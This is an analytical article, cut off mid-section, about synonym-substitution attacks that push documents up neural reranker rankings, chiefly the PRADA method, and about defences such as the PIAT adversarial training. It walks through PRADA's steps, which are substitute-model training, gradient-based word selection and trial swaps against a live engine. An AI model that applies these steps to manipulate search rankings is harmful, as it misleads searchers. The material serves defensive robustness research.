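# Defending neural rerankers against word-substitution promotion attacks

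## How swapping synonyms moves a document up the ranking

A neural reranker is a trained model that scores how well each document retrieved by a search engine matches the user's query, then reorders the documents by score. Web search engines, online shops, and question-answering systems that pass retrieved text to a language model use rerankers. The score depends on a document's exact wording, and its writer usually cares how it ranks. In a word-substitution attack, the writer replaces a limited number of words with synonyms so that the reranker places the document higher, though the change does not benefit the person searching.

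Authors have gamed search rankings for about as long as search engines have existed. Older tricks, such as packing a page with the words of a popular query, leave obvious traces, while swapping in a few synonyms leaves fewer. Authors have a strong incentive to try, because higher results get far more clicks. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) puts the click rate in major search engines at 36.4% for the first result, 12.5% for the second and 2.2% for the tenth.

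### Two-stage search

Rerankers are too slow to run over a whole collection, so search happens in two stages. A fast retriever first searches the collection, which can hold millions of documents, and returns a shortlist of perhaps 100 to 1,000. In the attack literature, the retriever is usually BM25, a formula that counts how often the query's words occur in a document, gives rare words more weight and corrects for document length. The reranker then rescores only the shortlist.

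The standard design for the second stage is the cross-encoder, which joins the query and one document into a single input and runs it through a network such as BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Every word of the query can interact with every word of the document, and the network outputs one number, the relevance score $f(q,d)$. A dual encoder instead turns the query and the document into two separate vectors and compares those. This takes much less computation at query time because the search engine can compute the document vectors in advance, but it loses the word-by-word comparison. A cross-encoder needs one pass through the network per candidate. In *CeQe* (2026), reranking 128 passages on a data-centre GPU took 43.5 milliseconds per query with MiniLM, a small cross-encoder, and 409.6 milliseconds with the larger BGE.

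Most experiments on attacking rerankers use MS MARCO, a public benchmark that Microsoft built from Bing queries. It has two versions, and the difference matters for synonym attacks. The document version contains 3.21 million web documents averaging 1,129 words, and the passage version contains 8.84 million passages averaging 58 words. Nearly every query has a single document marked as relevant.

When each query has one relevant document, a natural measure of quality is how far down the searcher has to read to find it. MRR@10 (mean reciprocal rank) takes 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document, or 0 if that document is not in the top 10, and averages over queries. If the relevant documents for three queries are at ranks 1, 4 and 15, the score is (1 + 1/4 + 0)/3, or about 0.417. If a manipulated document then pushes the relevant one on the first query down to rank 2, the score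 falls to 0.25. If this happens on the second query instead, the relevant document moves from rank 4 to rank 5 and the score falls only to 0.4. MRR@10 is therefore very sensitive to changes at the top of the ranking and unaffected by changes below rank 10.

Judged by MRR@10, reranking is well worth the extra computation. In *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models*, Chen, He and colleagues (2023) reranked BM25's top 1,000 passages with a MiniLM cross-encoder, which raised MRR@10 on the MS MARCO passages from 0.184 to 0.395.

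### Which rerankers are in use

*How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 reranking methods and grouped them by how many documents the model takes at once. Pointwise rerankers score one document at a time. They include BERT cross-encoders and monoT5, a text-generating model fine-tuned to output "true" or "false" for relevance, with the probability of "true" as the score. Pairwise rerankers compare documents two by two. Listwise rerankers take many candidates together and return an order, which is a common way to use large language models for reranking. *Re$^3$Rank* (2026) tested GPT-6.1-sol and GPT-6-luna this way. Each received 50 candidates in one prompt and returned the ten most useful.

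Whether a language model improves ranking depends on the queries. In *The Embedder's Dilemma*, El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026) measured ranking quality with nDCG@10, which scores the order of the top ten results out of 100. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of queries that need reasoning, a listwise language model raised the score from 22.3 to 35.1. On the more ordinary queries of the BEIR benchmark, a strong first-stage retriever scored 63.1 by itself, while the best reranked pipeline scored only 60.3.

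Small cross-encoders are still in use and sometimes beat larger, newer rerankers. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a comparison of 20 reranker configurations on 93 queries, older cross-encoders trained on MS MARCO beat both newer rerankers and listwise language models, though the evaluation set probably favoured them. *Listwise Cross-Encoder Fine-Tuning vs. Agentic Instruction Tuning for LLM Rerankers* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned cross-encoder with 109 million parameters beat a 4-billion-parameter reranker on a medical task, and models of the smaller size run on ordinary processors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points to BERT-based cross-encoders in Walmart's search engine. The BERT rerankers in the attack and defence papers are therefore old by 2026 standards but not obsolete. The experiments below do not settle how far the findings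 apply to listwise language models.

### The attack, stated formally

Write a document as a sequence of $M$ words, $d = (w_1, \dots, w_M)$. For each word $w$ there is a set $S_w$ of permitted synonyms, which includes $w$ itself. The attacker has a substitution budget $\epsilon$, a number between 0 and 1, and may replace at most $\epsilon \cdot M$ words. The documents within reach are then

$$\mathbb{B}(d,\epsilon) = \{\, d' : \|d'-d\|_0 \le \epsilon M \ \text{ and } \ w'_m \in S_{w_m} \text{ for every } m \,\},$$

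where $\|d'-d\|_0$ is the number of positions at which the two documents differ. The attacker looks for a $d'$ in this set with

$$f(q,d') > f(q,d)$$

and the same meaning as $d$. This is in substance the definition of Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, with the synonym sets written out as Wu and colleagues do in their 2022 paper. Notation varies a little. *RobustMask* (2025) gives the budget as a count, $R$ words out of $T$, and adds that in practice the defender does not know how the attacker picks the replacements.

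Suppose a passage has 58 words and every word has five synonyms. If the attacker has a budget of three words to replace, there are about 3.9 million versions of the passage. With a budget of 20 words, a common setting for passages, there are more than $10^{29}$. Nobody can run the reranker on all of them, which is the basic difficulty for both attacker and defender. The attacker has to find one version that works without trying them all, and a defender who wants a guarantee has to prove that no version works without checking each one.

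Only the synonym sets enforce the "same meaning" condition in the definition, so a poor synonym list permits edits that a reader would find odd or wrong. The inequality also concerns only the document's score, and a higher score doesn't change the document's rank if the increase is smaller than the gap to the next document up.

### PRADA

Researchers have tested most of these defences against the PRADA attack. *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who can send queries to the search engine and see the order of the results, but cannot see the scores or inside the model. The attacker works in four steps.

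The attacker first trains a BERT model as a substitute for the real reranker. For each of many queries, the real reranker returns a ranked list of 100 documents, and the attacker labels the top document relevant and the other 99 irrelevant. The training loss for a pair is $\max(0,\, 1 - f_s(\text{top}) + f_s(\text{other}))$, where $f_s$ is the substitute's score. The loss is zero once the top document scores at least 1 higher than the other. On the passages, the substitute performed almost as well as the real model, with an MRR@10 of 0.331 against 0.344.

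The attacker next chooses which words to replace. They use a loss of the same form, with the target document in place of the top one and every other document on the list as a competitor. The loss is large when the competitors outscore the target. Because the attacker owns the substitute model, they can compute the gradient of this loss with respect to each word's embedding, the vector that represents the word in the model. A large gradient means that a small change to the embedding would change the score a lot. The attacker keeps the 50 most influential words for a document, or 20 for a passage.

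The attacker also uses the gradient to shift the vectors of the chosen words, in three small steps, to lower the loss. The shifted vectors do not correspond to real words, so for each original word the attacker picks the synonym whose vector is closest to the shifted one. The synonyms come from a set of word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to place synonyms, but not antonyms, near each other.

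Finally, the attacker tries the swaps one at a time on the real search engine, keeping only those that improve the document's rank.

Wu and colleagues tested which steps of the attack matter. On MS MARCO documents, the full attack succeeded 96.7% of the time. Success was 94.7% when random shifts of the vectors replaced the gradient steps, and 86.1% with randomly chosen words. It fell to 39.6% when the researchers dropped the last stage and put in whatever words lay nearest to the shifted vectors. The attack's success therefore seems to come mostly from trying real synonyms and keeping what works, and less from the gradients. On a live web engine, each trial would mean republishing the page and waiting for the engine to index it again, which is slow but possible for someone with money at stake.

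Keeping the model secret helps very little. Giving the attacker full access to the target raised the success rate only from 96.7% to 96.8% on documents and from 91.4% to 94.4% on passages. Attacks using a BERT substitute also succeeded about 96% of the time against two older neural rankers with quite different designs.

In one example from the paper, a web page about the government of Japan ranked 60th for the query "government does do". PRADA replaced "today" with "currently", "useful" with "helpful" and "constitutional" with "constitution", among other changes, and the page rose to 35th. The attack also changed "did japan have" to "did japan has" and an "it" to "he". Some of the substitutes are not synonyms, because they are only neighbours of the original words in a vector space.

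Findings differ on how much readers notice. Wu and colleagues had three people judge whether documents looked normal, and the attacked documents scored 0.85 against 0.88 for the originals. In a similar test by Chen and colleagues, with 32 passages per method, the attacked passages scored 0.45 against 0.69 for the originals. Each swap matters more in a short passage, which may partly explain why the results differ. Researchers have since moved on to attacks that insert whole generated sentences (surveyed in *Led to Mislead*, 2026) or have a trained language model write the manipulated text (as in *VerTox*, 2026).

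### What counts as success

Against undefended BERT rerankers, PRADA had a success rate of 96.7% on MS MARCO documents, with 4.0% of the words changed, and 91.4% on passages, with 7.8% changed. That is roughly 45 words in a document of average length and four or five in an average passage. The test covered 200 queries in each version of the benchmark. For each query, the researchers attacked nine documents, one drawn at random from each block of ten ranks between 11 and 100.

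Attack success rate here means the share of attacked documents that rise in the ranking, even by one place. If nine attacked documents each climb from rank $n$ to rank $n-1$, the rate is 100% and no searcher will notice. If one of them instead jumps from rank 60 to rank 3 while the other eight stay put, the rate is only 11%, even though a manipulated document is now near the top of the page.

Word swaps can raise a document's rank even under a formula they were not designed to attack. Liu and colleagues (2023) took documents altered to fool BERT and ranked them with BM25, which has no learned sense of meaning, and 56.4% of them rose. Some swaps will happen to add a query word, and when a hundred candidates have similar scores, a small increase can move a document up a place.

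Later researchers re-ran PRADA and also measured how far the documents moved. In the table, a dash marks a figure the paper does not give. TREC DL 2019 is a set of 43 test queries over the MS MARCO passages.

| Study | Reranker | Documents attacked | Ranked higher than before | Average gain in places | Reached the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | BERT | MS MARCO documents, ranks 11–100 | 96.7% | – | – |
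| Wu and colleagues | BERT | MS MARCO passages, ranks 11–100 | 91.4% | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues | MiniLM | MS MARCO passages, ranks 51–100 | 77.9% | 23.2 | 3.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | MiniLM | MS MARCO passages, last five of about 1,000 | 68.0% | 65.2 | 0.02% |

Of the passages that started between ranks 51 and 100, more than three quarters rose, but only about one in 28 reached the top ten.

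In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) repeated the PRADA attack on TREC DL 2019 with full access to the models. It succeeded 96.7% of the time against a BERT reranker, raising documents by about 18 places on average, and 69.8% of the time against monoT5, raising them by about 12. The choice of reranker therefore matters a good deal even without a defence. They also tested a much simpler attack that takes the word that best sums up the query and substitutes it for the most similar word in the document. This promoted 38% of the documents under BERT and 54% under monoT5. They left rerankers based on large language models to future work.

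The attack can still do harm. A document that starts at rank 12 needs to climb only a few places to reach the first page, and Chen and colleagues' sample leaves such documents out. Liu and colleagues (2023) used MRR to measure the damage to searchers. For each of 1,000 queries on the MS MARCO passages, they attacked nine passages from ranks 11 to 100, allowing up to 20 substitutions in each. Against an undefended BERT reranker, the attack success rate was 92.1%, and MRR@10 fell by about a sixth, from 0.3831 to 0.3225. Every list contained nine manipulated passages at once, so an engine with one manipulated passage on an occasional list would lose far less.

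### Empirical and certified defences

Defences come in two kinds, and their results mean different things. An empirical defence makes the reranker hold up better against the attacks that its designers tried. Typically they generate manipulated documents, train the model on them, attack it again and report how much the success rate fell. These tests cover only a sample of the possible manipulations. The PRADA attack, for example, tries at most 20 versions of a passage on the real reranker, one for each selected word, out of the vast number that the budget allows. Even if all 20 fail, a better search might find one that succeeds. In their 2022 paper, Wu and colleagues describe the likely outcome as an arms race, in which each empirical defence lasts until someone designs a stronger attack.

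A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every permitted edit. The version that suits search is certified top-$K$ robustness, which means that, for one query's list, no document ranked below $K$ can enter the top $K$, whichever $d'$ the attacker chooses from its set of permitted edits. The guarantee applies only to that set, so a certificate for swaps from one synonym list does not cover a word from outside the list or an added sentence. If the proof fails for a list, the defender learns nothing about that list's robustness. For CertDR, a certified defence, researchers report a conditional success rate, which is not comparable with the ordinary success rate.

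Either kind of defence should be judged by how much it lowers ranking quality on documents that nobody has manipulated. Most documents are of this kind, so the loss affects every query. Liu and colleagues' attack lowered the undefended BERT reranker's MRR@10 by 0.06, which gives a rough yardstick. If a defence lowers MRR@10 by more than that when nothing has been manipulated, searchers are worse off on an ordinary day than they would be with no defence and nine manipulated passages in the list.

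A defence's coverage also matters, meaning which edits it addresses, how many per document, and for what share of queries. A strong result against attacks that change a few words may be weak evidence of how well the defence handles attacks that change 20.

The last question is whether the defence was tested against an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and designs the attack around it. Replaying documents made to fool the undefended model is an easy test to pass, because a defence can make those particular edits ineffective while leaving others just as effective. Letting PRADA query the defended reranker is a harder test, because the substitute then imitates the defended model and the trial swaps run against it. It is harder still to withstand an attacker who also changes the search for swaps to exploit the weaknesses that remain.

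## Training the ranker to keep its order under substitution (PIAT)

The most direct empirical defence is to change how the reranker is trained. Liu and colleagues proposed perturbation-invariant adversarial training (PIAT), in which the model scores a list of candidates as written and again with some of the documents attacked, and training penalises the difference. Ordinary adversarial training also uses attacked documents, but as extra examples, each labelled relevant or irrelevant. PIAT's penalty needs no such labels because it compares the model's scores for the two versions of the list. Once trained, a PIAT reranker runs exactly like an undefended one, so it takes no longer per query.

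Liu and colleagues derived the penalty from a theory of ranking errors. The theory is looser than it looks, but it explains why the training loss has two parts.

### Natural error and boundary error

The theory adapts an earlier one about classifiers, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019). That paper considers a model that sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of its score, and an attacker who can shift each input a small distance. The natural error is the share of inputs that the model misclassifies without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that the attacker can push across the line between the classes. No input belongs to both groups, so the two shares add up to the robust error, which is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong under attack.

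A toy example in the same paper shows how lowering one error can raise the other. The inputs are points on a line divided into narrow strips whose correct class alternates. A perfect classifier has a natural error of 0, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can shift any point into the next strip. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the points, but no shift changes its answer, so its robust error is only 50%. Similarly, a reranker that sorts documents by upload date would be immune to synonym substitution but useless for search.

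To carry this over to search, write $\pi(d)$ for the place at which the reranker puts document $d$, with 1 at the top, and $y(d)$ for the place where $d$ belongs. In substance, Liu and colleagues define the natural ranking error as the chance that a document is in the wrong place:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} = \Pr[\,\pi(d) \neq y(d)\,].$$

A classifier has one dividing line, at a score of zero. A ranked list has no such line, so each document gets its own ranking decision boundary, which is the place directly above the one where it belongs, $y(d)-1$. A document that belongs in 35th place crosses its boundary on reaching 34th. The boundary ranking error is the chance that a document is in the right place but some permitted edit lifts it to its boundary or beyond:

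$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}} = \Pr[\,\pi(d) = y(d) \ \text{ and some } d' \in \mathbb{B}(d,\epsilon) \text{ has } \pi(d') \le y(d)-1\,].$$

Here $\mathbb{B}(d,\epsilon)$ is the set of versions of $d$ that the substitution budget allows, and $\pi(d')$ is the rank $d'$ would have if it replaced $d$ and the other documents were unchanged. The robust ranking error is again the sum of the natural and boundary errors, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$. If 40% of documents are misplaced and an attacker can lift half of the remaining 60%, the boundary error is 30% and the robust error is 70%.

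### Theorem 1

Nobody can train a model to lower the boundary error directly, since that would require knowing where every document belongs. Theorem 1 replaces it with something that depends only on the model:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}} \le \Pr[\,\text{some } d' \in \mathbb{B}(d,\epsilon) \text{ has } \pi(d') \neq \pi(d)\,].$$

The right-hand side is the chance that some permitted edit changes a document's rank. If it is zero, no permitted edit changes the ranking, and the model has perturbation invariance. The inequality holds because if a document is in its right place and an edit can lift it over its boundary, then an edit can change its rank, so every case counted on the left side is also counted on the right.

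The printed proof uses a less secure argument. Zhang and colleagues could test whether an attack had crossed the dividing line by multiplying the scores before and after it, because a product of zero or less means that the sign has changed or that a score was exactly zero. Liu and colleagues apply this test to ranks. In effect, they multiply the document's distance from its boundary before the edit by its distance afterwards, and treat a product of zero or less as equivalent to a change in rank.

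For ranks, these conditions are not equivalent. Suppose a document belongs in 35th place, so its boundary is 34th, but the reranker puts it 60th. An edit that lifts it to 50th changes its rank, but the distances from the boundary are 26 and 16, so their product is positive. The equivalence also fails in the other direction. If the reranker puts the document 34th, exactly on its boundary, the first distance is zero, so the product is zero even when no edit moves the document.

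The bound in Theorem 1 holds despite the faulty step because the boundary error counts only documents that are already in the right place. Such a document is exactly one place below its boundary, so the first distance is 1 and the product equals the second distance. The second distance is zero or less only if the edit raises the document by at least one place, which changes its rank.

Liu and colleagues also argue that the bound is tight, with a gap between its two sides no larger than the natural error. This follows if one counts only edits that promote a document, as the definition of the attack does. The right-hand side then exceeds the left only because of documents that were already misplaced and that an edit can move, and their share cannot exceed the share of all misplaced documents.

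A gap bounded by the natural error is guaranteed to be small only if the natural error is small, and the natural error is large when documents must be in their exact places. Suppose a list counts as correct only when all 100 documents are in the right place. Even a reranker with an independent 90% chance of getting each place right would produce a correct list only about once in 38,000 tries, so its natural error would be almost exactly 1. The error can still be high when counted document by document, because one mistake can misplace many documents. If a reranker puts one document 35th instead of 60th and makes no other mistake, the 25 documents it passes each move down one place, so 26 of the 100 are misplaced.

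A high natural error also keeps the boundary error small, even for an undefended reranker, because only correctly placed documents count towards it. If 1% of documents are exactly in place, the boundary error is at most 0.01. The attack raised 92.1% of its target documents against the undefended BERT reranker, so for those targets the right-hand side of Theorem 1 is at least 0.92. A probability can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound tells us little.

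MS MARCO, the benchmark Liu and colleagues used, does not provide a correct order to measure against. *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues, 2021) reports that 6,590 of the 6,980 queries in the passage version's development set have a single passage marked relevant, and none has more than four. When a query has one label and 100 candidates, there is no basis in the data for ordering the other 99. The labelled passage is not necessarily the best one either, because the annotators saw about ten passages per query and picked one that contained an answer. Arabzadeh and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare the labelled passage with a neural ranker's first choice, and the workers preferred the ranker's choice in 2,996 of the 5,112 queries where the two differed.

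The right-hand side of Theorem 1 is still useful because a search company could estimate it on its own documents without labels. It also matters in itself because a writer who can move a document with synonyms is a problem whether or not the document was ranked correctly to begin with. But an attack success rate gives only a lower estimate of this quantity, because PRADA tries few of the permitted edits. Like that rate, the theorem counts a climb of one place as much as a jump into the top ten.

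### From ranks to a training loss

A network learns by following gradients, and a rank has no useful gradient. It stays constant while a score creeps up and then jumps by one when the score passes a neighbour's. PIAT therefore replaces both errors with smooth quantities and minimises a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{nat}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

The first term is an ordinary ranking loss on unaltered documents, which is low when the labelled passage outscores the others. The second is the penalty for a difference between the clean and the attacked list. The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the penalty disappears and this is standard training. At 0 the labels disappear, and a model could reach a perfect score by ignoring what documents contain. (Zhang and colleagues' loss has a similar dial, and in their striped example one end of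 it gives the perfect classifier and the other the classifier that always answers "positive".)

Liu and colleagues tried three forms of the penalty, all of which start by turning scores into probabilities. Take three documents with clean scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. One can read these as each document's chance of deserving first place. If an attacker edits the last document and raises its score to 3, the probabilities become 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, and that document moves from last place to first.

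The KL version uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For clean probabilities $p_i$ and attacked probabilities $q_i$, it is $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$. In the example, $\ln(p_i/q_i)$ is 1 for each of the two unaltered documents and $-2$ for the attacked one, so the divergence is $0.67 + 0.24 - 2 \times 0.09 = 0.73$.

*Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2008) proposes ListMLE, a loss computed on complete orders. ListMLE treats a ranking as a series of draws from the remaining documents, with each document's probability of being drawn proportional to $e$ to the power of its score. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the desired order, which in PIAT is the order before the attack. That order has probability $0.665 \times 0.731 = 0.486$ under the clean scores, giving a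 loss of 0.72, and $0.245 \times 0.119 = 0.029$ under the attacked scores, giving a loss of 3.53.

ListNet, which the 2007 paper *Learning to Rank* introduced, compares the probabilities of all possible orders under two sets of scores. Three documents have six possible orders, but a hundred have more than $10^{157}$. According to *Listwise Learning to Rank by Exploring Unique Ratings* (2020), this is why people generally run ListNet only on each document's probability of ranking first. That makes it very close to the KL version. Xia and colleagues write the ListNet loss with the target distribution first, as the KL version does, but Liu and colleagues put the attacked distribution first. On first-place probabilities, this swap changes the penalty in the example from 0.73 to 1.00.

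The table adds a milder attack, which raises the last document's score to 1.1, just enough to overtake the second. The ListNet row uses all six orders, with the attacked distribution first.

| Penalty | No attack (score 0) | Overtakes one document (1.1) | Overtakes both (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| ListNet | 0 | 0.19 | 1.29 |
| ListMLE | 0.72 | 1.32 | 3.53 |

The ListMLE penalty is 0.72 even when no words have been substituted. The model can lower it by spreading its clean scores further apart, for example to 0.27 with scores of 4, 2 and 0. So the penalty also rewards confidence in the existing order, even where that order is wrong. The KL penalty has the opposite weakness, since it falls to zero if the model gives every document the same score, and only the ordinary ranking loss discourages this.

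The middle column helps show whether the theory applies to the loss. Zhang and colleagues' proof requires the smooth stand-in to be at least 1 whenever an attack flips the sign, so that it never understates the error. Neither the KL penalty nor ListNet's has such a lower limit. The KL penalty is 0.07 after a real change of rank, and it could be smaller still if the two documents had been nearly tied. ListMLE's penalty does have a lower limit. If the attacked scores put the documents in a different order, some other order is at least as probable as the desired one, so the desired order has a probability of at most one half and the loss is at least $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Dividing the ListMLE penalty by $\ln 2$ therefore gives an upper limit on the chance that the attack changed the order, but only for the attacked documents that the model was shown.

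For the tightness argument, Liu and colleagues cite *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking*, by Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari. A surrogate loss is calibrated to a measure of ranking quality if driving the loss close to its minimum also drives the measure close to its best value. The paper proves that no convex loss is calibrated to average precision, expected reciprocal rank or pairwise disagreement, three common measures, though some convex losses are calibrated to the DCG family. However, Xia and colleagues show that minimising ListMLE with unlimited data leads to the best possible ranker by the strict standard of getting the whole order right, under an assumption about how the correct orders are distributed. Their result also assumes data with complete orders, which MS MARCO does not have. These results don't show that the PIAT loss is a bad one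 to train on, but support for it has to come from experiments.

### What the training achieved

For training, Liu and colleagues used PRADA to attack ten passages for each of 100,000 queries, a million passages in all, with up to 20 substitutions per passage. They tested on 1,000 other queries, with nine attacked passages each and the same substitution limit. They compared PIAT with two simpler defences. Data augmentation replaces random words in the training passages with synonyms, without using an attacker. Ordinary adversarial training uses attacked passages but keeps the usual ranking loss. The figures are for the BERT reranker, with PIAT using the ListNet penalty.

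| Training | MRR@10, clean | MRR@10, attacked | Loss from the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.3831 | 0.3225 | 0.0606 | 92.1% |
| Random synonym augmentation | 0.3705 | 0.3315 | 0.0390 | 63.2% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.3743 | 0.3451 | 0.0292 | 55.1% |
| PIAT (ListNet) | 0.3892 | 0.3728 | 0.0164 | 36.1% |

PIAT is best in every column. With nine manipulated passages in each list, it ranks slightly better than the augmented model does with none. The attack still works more than a third of the time, so about three of the nine attacked passages in a list rise, down from about eight before. MRR@10 drops so little that most of those three must do little harm to the relevant passage's rank.

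Augmentation and ordinary adversarial training look much worse when clean documents are counted too. Suppose some queries have nine manipulated passages each, as in the test, and the rest have none. Augmentation gains 0.0090 over standard training on the manipulated lists and loses 0.0126 on the clean ones, so it helps overall only if more than 58% of queries are under attack. Ordinary adversarial training gains 0.0226 and loses 0.0088, which lowers the threshold to 28%. Few search engines can be under attack on that scale. If these were the only options, most engines would serve their users better by leaving the reranker undefended and dealing with manipulation some other way. PIAT beats standard training on both manipulated and clean lists, so it helps whatever share of queries is under attack.

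At $\lambda = 1$ the penalty is gone, so clean MRR@10 would be that of standard training, 0.3831, which is below PIAT's 0.3892. Raising $\lambda$ from the setting used for the table to 1 must therefore make the clean ranking worse over some part of that range, even though more weight on the ordinary loss should favour clean quality. More weight on the penalty should favour robustness, so in that part of the range there is no trade-off, because a little of the penalty improves both.

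The result is compatible with the usual finding that robustness lowers quality, although the two seem to conflict. For retrievers that compare vectors, *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes the trade-off as a frontier along which neither property can improve unless the other gets worse. A model below the frontier can improve on both. The standard BERT reranker was probably below it, and ordinary adversarial training moved it in a poor direction.

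### Why clean quality rose

Incomplete labels may be one reason ordinary adversarial training hurts a ranker. This training treats an attacked passage as irrelevant if nobody had marked it relevant. But the survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) points out that MS MARCO's negative examples are only passages from BM25's results that nobody marked relevant, which doesn't make them irrelevant. Arabzadeh and colleagues quote the developers of RocketQA, a dense retriever, who inspected unlabelled passages near the top of their own rankings and judged 70% of them relevant or highly relevant. Extra training could well do harm by pushing down good passages that lack a label. PIAT's penalty ties the attacked passage to its place in the clean list without treating any passage as irrelevant, and it uses the whole list, including the 99 unlabelled passages.

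This would account for PIAT avoiding the loss that ordinary adversarial training suffers, but it doesn't obviously explain a gain over standard training. The natural candidate for that is regularization, which constrains a model during training so that it fits the quirks of its training data less closely. *SMART* (2019) added a penalty much like PIAT's to the fine-tuning of language models, so that small changes to the input would not change the output much, and argues that this prevents overfitting. But it expects the benefit mainly where training data are scarce, and MS MARCO has half a million training queries. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) found that altering the input text gave better robustness, while altering the embedding vectors inside the model improved performance on new data. PIAT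 alters the text, so on these findings one would expect it to improve robustness but not necessarily performance on new data.

Consistency penalties can also help when there is no attacker. In *Beyond Self-Consistency*, Ramazanli, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025) worked on the models that rank advertisements at Meta. They dropped some input features at random, added noise to others, and penalised the model for responding differently. The various methods they tried lowered prediction error by 0.1% to 0.3%, a worthwhile amount at that scale. Their preferred method was simpler than the consistency penalty and did better. It trains on the noisy copies with their original labels, but gives those copies a small weight in the loss. Since this is a form of data augmentation, the augmented model in Liu and colleagues' comparison may have done badly partly because the altered passages were weighted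 too heavily.

*Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026), on finding personal data in text, reports mixed results with R-Drop, which passes each example through the network twice with different parts switched off and penalises disagreement between the two outputs. In one training recipe, R-Drop raised the F1 score, a measure of tagging accuracy, by 0.6 points. In a later recipe with the same penalty weight, it lowered a similar score by 0.5 points.

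Liu and colleagues' experiment cannot separate these explanations, because it changes two things at once. Moving from augmentation to PIAT swaps random synonyms for attacked ones and also swaps the ordinary loss for the consistency penalty. Laid out as a grid, the results have an empty cell:

| | Ordinary ranking loss | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms | clean 0.3705, attack success 63.2% | not tested |
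| Attacked passages | clean 0.3743, attack success 55.1% | clean 0.3892, attack success 36.1% |

The experiments lack a control that combines PIAT's penalty with random synonym swaps instead of attacks. Under the ordinary loss, training on attacked passages instead of passages with random synonym swaps lowers the attack success rate by 8 points. Adding the consistency penalty to training on attacked passages lowers it by another 19. If these effects were additive, the missing control would have an attack success rate of about 44% and a clean MRR@10 of around 0.385. They may well not be additive, but based on these numbers, the penalty seems to reduce attack success more than using attacked passages does.

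The difference would matter to anyone using the method, because attacking a million passages with PRADA can mean trying up to 20 million individual swaps on the reranker. Random synonyms take almost no compute to generate. If they gave most of the benefit, a search company could retrain its reranker every week without running an attack.

The gain in quality on clean documents is small: 0.0061 over 1,000 queries is equivalent to moving the relevant passage from second place to first on about twelve of them. Since R-Drop both raised and lowered tagging quality by similar amounts, I would conclude only that PIAT did not reduce quality on clean documents. I would not count on an improvement in a different reranker or collection.

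### The same attack in training and in testing

The drop in attack success from 92.1% to 36.1% is too large to be an accident. It measures resistance to PRADA in a model that has already seen a million PRADA examples made with the same budget, and it does not show how the model resists.

The reranker may have learned that synonyms should not change a ranking, which is the aim of the training. It may also have learned to recognise PRADA, whose substitutions can leave grammatical errors such as "did japan has". A reranker could lower its penalty by learning to score passages with such errors lower than their other words would justify. It would then do well in this test but badly against an attacker with a better synonym list. It would also lower the rankings of honest writers whose grammar is poor, and an average over MS MARCO would barely show this.

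A study of news recommendation gives some idea of how much a defence weakens when it faces attacks it wasn't trained on. *PACT* (2026) defends against publishers who rewrite articles to push them up a recommender's list. Like PIAT, it trains the model to give consistent scores to the original and the rewritten text. The study tested it on rewrites from a family of language models not used in training. When the rewriting strategy being tested was also left out of training, rewritten articles gained 77 to 94 more positions on average than when it was included. A rival defence in the same comparison let articles gain between 534 and 1,693 positions, depending on the recommender. Most of the protection therefore seems to carry over to an unfamiliar strategy, though some is consistently lost. This may not hold for PIAT, which trained on only one attack, whereas *PACT* trains on a deliberately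 varied set.

Other manipulations are further from PIAT's training data. The survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (2024) describes attacks that mix changes to words, phrases and whole sentences, and one that inserts the word "true" into documents to exploit how monoT5 computes its scores. There is no particular reason to expect that training a model to ignore synonym substitutions will also make it robust to these attacks.

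A fairly easy test would show whether the PIAT model also resists other word-substitution attacks. One could keep the budget and the synonym list, change only how the attacker searches for swaps, and run that attack on the model. A success rate that stayed near 36% would mean the model had learned something about synonyms in general, while a return towards 90% would mean it had learned only about PRADA.

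## Adversarial training with other kinds of manipulation

Liu and colleagues left defence against attacks other than PRADA to future work. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested a wider set of manipulations in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They trained each model on one kind of manipulation, attacked it with every kind, and measured its ranking quality on twelve collections of unaltered documents.

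The study treats rerankers, dense retrievers and reward models alike because all three score text. Dense retrievers are dual encoders used for the first stage of search. Reward models score a language model's answers so that further training can favour the better ones. The reranker is a pointwise cross-encoder built on Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million parameters, so it is newer and larger than the BERT rerankers in the PIAT experiments.

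### The training methods

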